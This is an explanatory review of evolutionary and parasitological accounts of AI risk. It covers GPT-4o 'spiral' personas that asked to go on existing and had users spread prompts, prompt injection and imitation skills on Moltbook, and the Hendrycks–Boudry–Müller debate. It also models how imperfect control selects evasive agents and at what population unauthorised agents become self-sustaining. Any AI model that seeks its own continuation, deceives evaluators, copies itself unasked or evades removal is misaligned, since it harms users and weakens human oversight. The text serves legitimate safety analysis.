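In 2025, some people who spent a long time talking to chatbots, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, encountered similar personas that used mystical language, often about spirals, and asked to continue existing. The personas also encouraged users to post prompts that would bring out the same persona in another conversation, or messages meant for other AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from cases that volunteers collected online. These cases show that the pattern existed, but they give no reliable estimate of how common it was.

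"Persona parasitology", from February 2026, applies the study of parasites to these cases. It treats the parasite as a replicating pattern of information that can pass through both the user and the persona, and the persona as more like a symptom. On this view, a persona might sincerely want to help its user while the pattern behind it spreads in ways that harm the user.

The account predicts that how much harm a pattern does will depend partly on how it spreads. A pattern that needs a long relationship with one person does better if that person stays well, whereas one that spreads through mass posting can still succeed even if it exhausts its users. Vostinar's symbionts showed much the same contrast.

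Four differences from biology could upset such predictions, and the account states them itself:

- Text can be mixed freely, so strains may not remain distinct as biological lineages do.
- Language models can reason about what works, which could make adaptation faster and more deliberate than natural selection.
- Companies change or withdraw models within months, so a pattern may lose its host before it can adapt.
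- People control training, the models' behaviour and the platforms, and can change the conditions under which a pattern spreads.

The account's most testable prediction is that the personas would split into distinct strains, suited to different platforms, audiences and ways of spreading. If they still had the same style, behaviour and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Features that help a persona spread should persist, while decorative ones such as spirals should change.

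The available evidence is informal and is more about numbers than variety. In 2026, a moderator of an online forum about controlling AI estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, but had not counted them. In December 2025, another observer rechecked a set of earlier cases and found about half still active. The prediction remains unresolved, and to test it researchers would need to compare the personas' style, audience and means of spreading in 2025 with those in late 2026.

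Some critics attribute the decline to the retirement of GPT-4o, which they see as the source of the behaviour. In their view, training had taught that one model to produce flattering, mystical conversation because users responded to it, and the messages to other AIs were mostly incidental. But a parasite adapted to GPT-4o would also decline if it lost its host. Testing other models could help distinguish the two explanations. If prompts from old conversations reliably bring out the persona in those models, the pattern can spread without GPT-4o.

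Another objection is that the personas have no reproductive cycle of the kind Darwin described. Developers train models and then copy them exactly, so copying introduces no random variation. This is a good argument against treating the model as the replicator, but a weaker one against treating the posted text that way, because users and chatbots can copy and edit it.

Critics also argue that a capable model could adopt parasitic behaviour as a tactic and drop it when it stopped working. Its behaviour might then change quickly without any selection among competing versions. Defenders of the account reply that deliberate design and selection can work together, as in human culture, where people pass on useful customs without fully understanding why they work.

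In the proposed test, unchanged spirals may be poor evidence against selection. If familiar symbols help a movement recruit members, selection may keep them the same, as it has in some religions. The test also needs enough generations for differences to appear, and a small, shrinking population may not have provided them.

### Imitated tools and false identities

Agents that share skills have to decide whom to trust. A malicious skill can gain users by resembling a trusted one. This is similar to what biologists call aggressive mimicry, as when an anglerfish attracts prey with a lure that looks like food. The imitator is dangerous in these cases, unlike in Avida.

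Li cites results from the Simula Research Laboratory, which found a related kind of deception, prompt injection, in 2.6 per cent of the Moltbook content it analysed. A prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions instead of its owner's. The figure counts attempts and does not show how many agents obeyed, or how many skills or software packages imitate trusted ones.

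Even a direct count of imitations could be misleading. Suppose a library holds 10,000 skills and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, are malicious. If 40 of those imitate one popular skill, an agent searching for that skill finds 40 imitations and one original. The share of imitations among tools with the same label is the one to compare with the break-even share of mimics in Avida. Ranking the tools by past use could put the original first, if nobody can fake the usage counts.

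People or agents that make imitation tools can keep the features that deceived others before and change the rest. In doing so they supply variation and inheritance, while the agents or owners that install the tools determine which versions succeed. The process resembles the Bell Laboratories game Darwin.

Identities were also easy to fake on Moltbook. 404 Media found that the platform's exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the platform. In these cases, people gained attention by passing off human work as spontaneous machine behaviour.

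Asking a second agent to check an identity helps only if that agent has separate evidence. Kozobarich describes a test from *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with access to email and other tools, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. They treated their agreement as extra confirmation, but both had relied on the same sign of identity, so an attacker who compromised or forged it could have deceived them both.

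## Whether deployed AI agents meet the conditions of the simulations

People strongly influenced what got copied on Moltbook and Spore.fun, although nobody was in overall charge. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of selection counts as human control. If it does, experiments like Tierra, where nobody chose the survivors, are a poor guide to AI.

### Hendrycks's argument

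*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) started the dispute with an argument from two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He argues that companies and armed forces will use many different agents, keep those that perform best and copy the designs of more successful rivals. This provides the variation, inheritance and differences in success that selection requires.

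The second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as kinship, which Hendrycks does not expect to hold between AIs and people. The most influential agents will therefore probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has every option the first has and some extra ones. It will generally earn more, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks adds that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on years, and that many AI generations could pass within minutes.

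The example shows how competition can favour harmful agents, but the harmful agent still serves its owner. It doesn't show how competition would lead to agents that pursue their own survival.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that the further step does not follow. Dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and differences in success, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people killed aggressive dogs or did not breed from them. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection so broadly that it includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

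Domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people have bred fighting dogs and could select AI for use as weapons. Boudry and Friederich agree that feral AI would be dangerous.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (April 2026), draws much the same distinction between breeder scenarios, where humans control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where they do not. They hold that selfish behaviour is the default in an ecosystem, according to The Brighter Side of News's report *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. NeuroLogica Blog's *Evolving AI* (2026) quotes their claim that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation".

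The paper's main example is Tierra, where parasites and cheaters appeared without any reward for exploitation. But it is too strong to say that exploitation appears reliably, because an ecosystem's rules determine whether it is a good way to get copied. Tierra's parasites depended on a rule that let programs run one another's code, and Evita, which lacked that rule, had no parasites. The paper also cites the experiments with parasites in Avida, but researchers wrote the first of those parasites.

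Müller and colleagues see a danger in breeding too. Selecting cows for milk doesn't help them escape, but selecting AI for cognitive ability may close the cognitive gap that lets humans stay in control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This offers some reassurance about motives but less about abilities, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to write code and operate other computers.

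Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry most directly about whether selection by many parties still counts as breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues think the resulting mixture of users, hobbyists and competitors resembles ecology more than breeding. For instance, a company may select for docility, and a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their different preferences made it less likely that one type would take over.

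Boudry is right that having many selectors is different from having none. But a measure of success can have effects that the people who chose it didn't intend, as when a payment rule filled the simulated arithmetic market with agents that gave wrong answers. Selectors are likely to breed out exploitation only if they notice the harm and suffer from it themselves, and a company whose agent wins contracts by lying may do neither.

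### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to PNAS, the journal that had published the original paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry answered them online in *What Does AI Want?*

The reply begins with the precautionary principle. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths, for example when countries avoid nuclear power and burn fossil fuels instead, but accepts that a principle limited to catastrophes may be reasonable. The two sides favor similar restrictions and differ mainly on how near the danger is. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works,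 calls for complete human control over AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong because breeders will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes the risk but points out that animal breeders worked this way for millennia. Digital evolution supports Müller and colleagues more on this point. Ofria decided which Avida organisms survived, and they still evolved to stop replicating whenever he tested them.

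The reply argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. This leverage could help them gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. A moth's misleading wing pattern spreads because it fools predators, but a deployed model isn't copied more often when it fools someone.

That test is useful, and its result depends on what gets copied. One lie to a customer does not affect how many copies of a model exist. But if the lie wins a contract and the owner reuses the agent's instructions, the instructions have spread because the lie worked. Boudry also argues that deception reduces a model's success because AI companies retrain models that show it, which holds for deception the companies detect.

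As evidence that the danger is close, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

The last point is the original paper's comparison with COVID-19, in which Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while humans have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes in advance.

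### When imperfect control selects for resistance

Both sides also accept the original paper's argument that any attempt to control evolving AI will favour variants that evade it, unless the control is completely effective. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose that 10,000 unauthorised agents include ten of a type that is harder to detect. In each round, defenders remove 90 per cent of the ordinary agents and 50 per cent of the evasive ones. If the survivors triple before the next round, the number of ordinary agents falls to 30 per cent of its previous level, while the number of evasive agents grows by half. After five rounds, about 100 agents remain, but 76 of them are evasive, and the number of evasive agents is still rising.

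If the survivors multiply by only 1.5 between rounds, the evasive type also shrinks, by a quarter per round, although its share of the dying population grows. Imperfect control favours evasion whenever agents have heritable differences in how well they evade, but has no selective effect if all the agents are identical. It produces a resistant population only if the evasive type can replace its losses.

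### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to other instances
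- whether it can change them, for example by rewriting or merging
- what makes some variants more successful than others, such as benchmarks, engagement or evasion
- which outside resources it has access to, such as browsers, cloud computing or robots

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories, tools and merged models came from. They could release a system only if, among other requirements, it could not deploy itself unsupervised or acquire cloud computing on its own, and it passed shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

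These conditions are mostly prohibitions, and Rana and Singh do not specify how much inherited variation makes a system evolvable. Researchers could use lineage records to help answer that by comparing how far a prompt spreads with how far it would spread by chance, as Bedau and colleagues did for digital organisms.

### Control over copying and success

Tierra's programs copied themselves, and success meant leaving copies. With AI models, developers still decide which ones to train and release, even when software does much of the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on coding benchmarks. Müller and colleagues regard the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the benchmarks, so the process is still selective breeding.

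Humans can control selection without controlling variation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power each design receives. Average fitness may fall, because an AI can design successors worse than itself. Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a successor that keeps copying itself unchanged.

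In the model, if fitness is the sum of an AI's real ability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, selection increases both. Harris therefore suggests allocating resources by performance on objective tasks. This would remove the reward for impressing an evaluator, but Ofria's organisms passed an objective test without having the property he wanted. The model leaves out communication between AIs, so it cannot show how they might exploit one another.

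People have less control over prompts, skills and memories. An agent can save text from another agent without a developer deciding that it should, and the text that spreads may just be the text that agents see most often. Prompts, skills and memories come closer to having emergent fitness than anything else AI agents copy.

### Copying fidelity

Evolution requires copies that are accurate but not perfect. Tierra's programs could not avoid errors, because Ray's simulator introduced them. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that language models can avoid errors, since copying a file of weights normally changes nothing. The table shows the outcome of each way of reproducing that Hintze considered.

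| What the offspring receives | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| A program that trains it from scratch | Errors when the parent writes out the program | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Weights altered by a program that they encode | Mutations made by that program | Breaks down, stops changing, or adapts a little and stalls |
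| A program, plus teaching by its parent | Errors in the parent's output | Inherits the program almost exactly but only part of the knowledge |

In the second case, a 1,791-byte program trained a small model to write out that same program. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. The rest had fatal errors, because nearly every character in the program mattered. Hintze also tried adding comments, which have no effect when the program runs. A harmless error appeared in one comment, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it.

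Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program, and five of the nine leading models that Hintze tested wrote working versions of their own. But the models that reproduced had at most 1.2 million parameters. Teaching a single successor required billions of tokens and days of computing even with one of the smallest real language models. Hintze considers this kind of reproduction currently infeasible for large models.

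The self-copying systems that Müller and colleagues cite could multiply without evolving if they copied their weights exactly. Selection might favour exact copying, because most mutations are harmful.

Developers also use less exact methods, such as training one model on another's output. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that a simple version of this process behaves exactly like genetic drift, in which features spread or disappear by chance. But language models that Gilestro made by merging specialist models outperformed all their parents, so merging can produce variation that selection could use.

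Text is the easiest material to evolve, because an agent can copy or rewrite a prompt or skill with little compute. The main difference from Tierra is that the changes are rarely random.

### Access to one another's instructions

Tierra's first parasite needed neighbours whose code it could run. AI agents are similarly open to outsiders because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Installing a stranger's skill gives its author even more influence over the agent.

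Text that persuades an agent to pass it on resembles Stringmol's parasites more than Tierra's, because the agent does the copying. But an agent, unlike a Stringmol replicator, may recognise the text and refuse to copy it. Rana and Singh propose measures that would also make such copying harder, such as having agents run code in isolation and giving each variant a digital signature that its issuer could revoke.

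### Variety in the population

Parasites found usable code almost everywhere in Tierra because all the programs descended from one ancestor. Agents that run on the same model are also alike, so a message that misleads one will probably mislead many others. Differences in their prompts, tools and memories may not protect them from a weakness in the model they share.

Variety limits how far a single exploit can spread, but it also provides more material for selection, including selection for exploitation. In Avida, parasites seem to have held back whichever hosts were most common. Boudry's point about different human preferences applies to the variety of uses, and agents with different uses may still share the same underlying model. Lineage records would show how many agents share a model, a prompt or a tool.

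### The speed of defence

Hosts and parasites in Tierra both had to wait for mutations. Developers can identify an attack and update every agent they run, without waiting for resistant agents to multiply. Boudry therefore expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without a catastrophe. New viruses gain a temporary advantage, but defenders respond long before a virus infects every computer.

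Most computer viruses do not evolve, as Boudry and Friederich note, so this record mainly shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers. It is less reassuring about AI that evolves. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects such AI to change faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it learns and design its own improvements. Defenders can also use AI, so faster change does not necessarily favour attackers.

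Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In digital evolution, parasites often did, as in Barricelli's worlds and most of the Stringmol runs on a grid. The natural record may be misleading, since the host species we can study are the ones that survived their parasites.

### A critical population size

A population of agents can become dangerous without evolving, simply by growing. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of unauthorised agents that try to add more agents while defenders shut some of them down. Their model uses these quantities:

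- *N* is the number of active agents.
- *q* is the chance that one agent succeeds in an attempt to add others.
- κ is the average number of agents added per existing agent after a success.
- μ is the share of agents lost in the time one attempt takes.

If each agent works independently, the population gains κ*qN* agents on average during each attempt and loses μ*N*. It grows only if

κ*q* > μ.

This condition does not depend on the number of agents. If κ = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1, a population of 100 gains five agents and loses ten, while a population of 10,000 gains 500 and loses 1,000, so both shrink by 5%.

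The result changes if the agents cooperate on one shared attempt. Its chance of success, *p*(*N*), rises with the number of agents because they can divide the work and share what they find. The population now grows if

κ*p*(*N*) > μ.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion. If *p*₀ is the chance of success for a tested group of *N*₀ agents, then

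*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β),

where β measures how much cooperation helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.035, so each doubling reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. With κ and μ as before, growth requires a success rate above 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
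| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 111 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

The critical population size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would find that they could not sustain a population, although 1,000 of the same agents could. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

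The threshold is very sensitive to the assumed values. If 16 agents succeed 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, it falls to about 240. If defenders remove 11 per cent of agents per attempt instead of 10, it rises to about 950.

It also depends on the simplifying assumptions that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows, resources do not run out, and larger populations are no easier to detect. The most important assumption is that additional agents keep contributing useful work. When Crawley and Tanaka assumed that work grew more slowly than the population, the threshold rose to 1,714. When they assumed that agents in large groups interfered with one another, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grew.

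The equations also track averages, which can mislead when each attempt either succeeds or fails completely. At the threshold, one attempt in five succeeds. With the values used here, a success enlarges the population by 40 per cent and a failure shrinks it by 10 per cent, so one success and four failures leave it at 1.4 × 0.9⁴, or 92 per cent of its original size. A typical population would therefore need to be well above 463 to keep growing, though a lucky one could grow from a smaller size.

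Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any current population is near its threshold. The closest data they found come from a software security test with one, four and 16 agents, which did not involve adding agents. Fitting their formula to these results gave values of β between 0.025 and 0.069. In the example, that range alone would put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing populations gradually in controlled environments, measuring how success changes with size, and repeating the estimate for each new generation of models.

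If a threshold exists, defenders need not find every agent. Removing 60 per cent of a population of 1,000 would leave 400, too few to sustain themselves in the example. The survivors would then tend to die out under the usual rate of losses, unless they first became better at evading removal.
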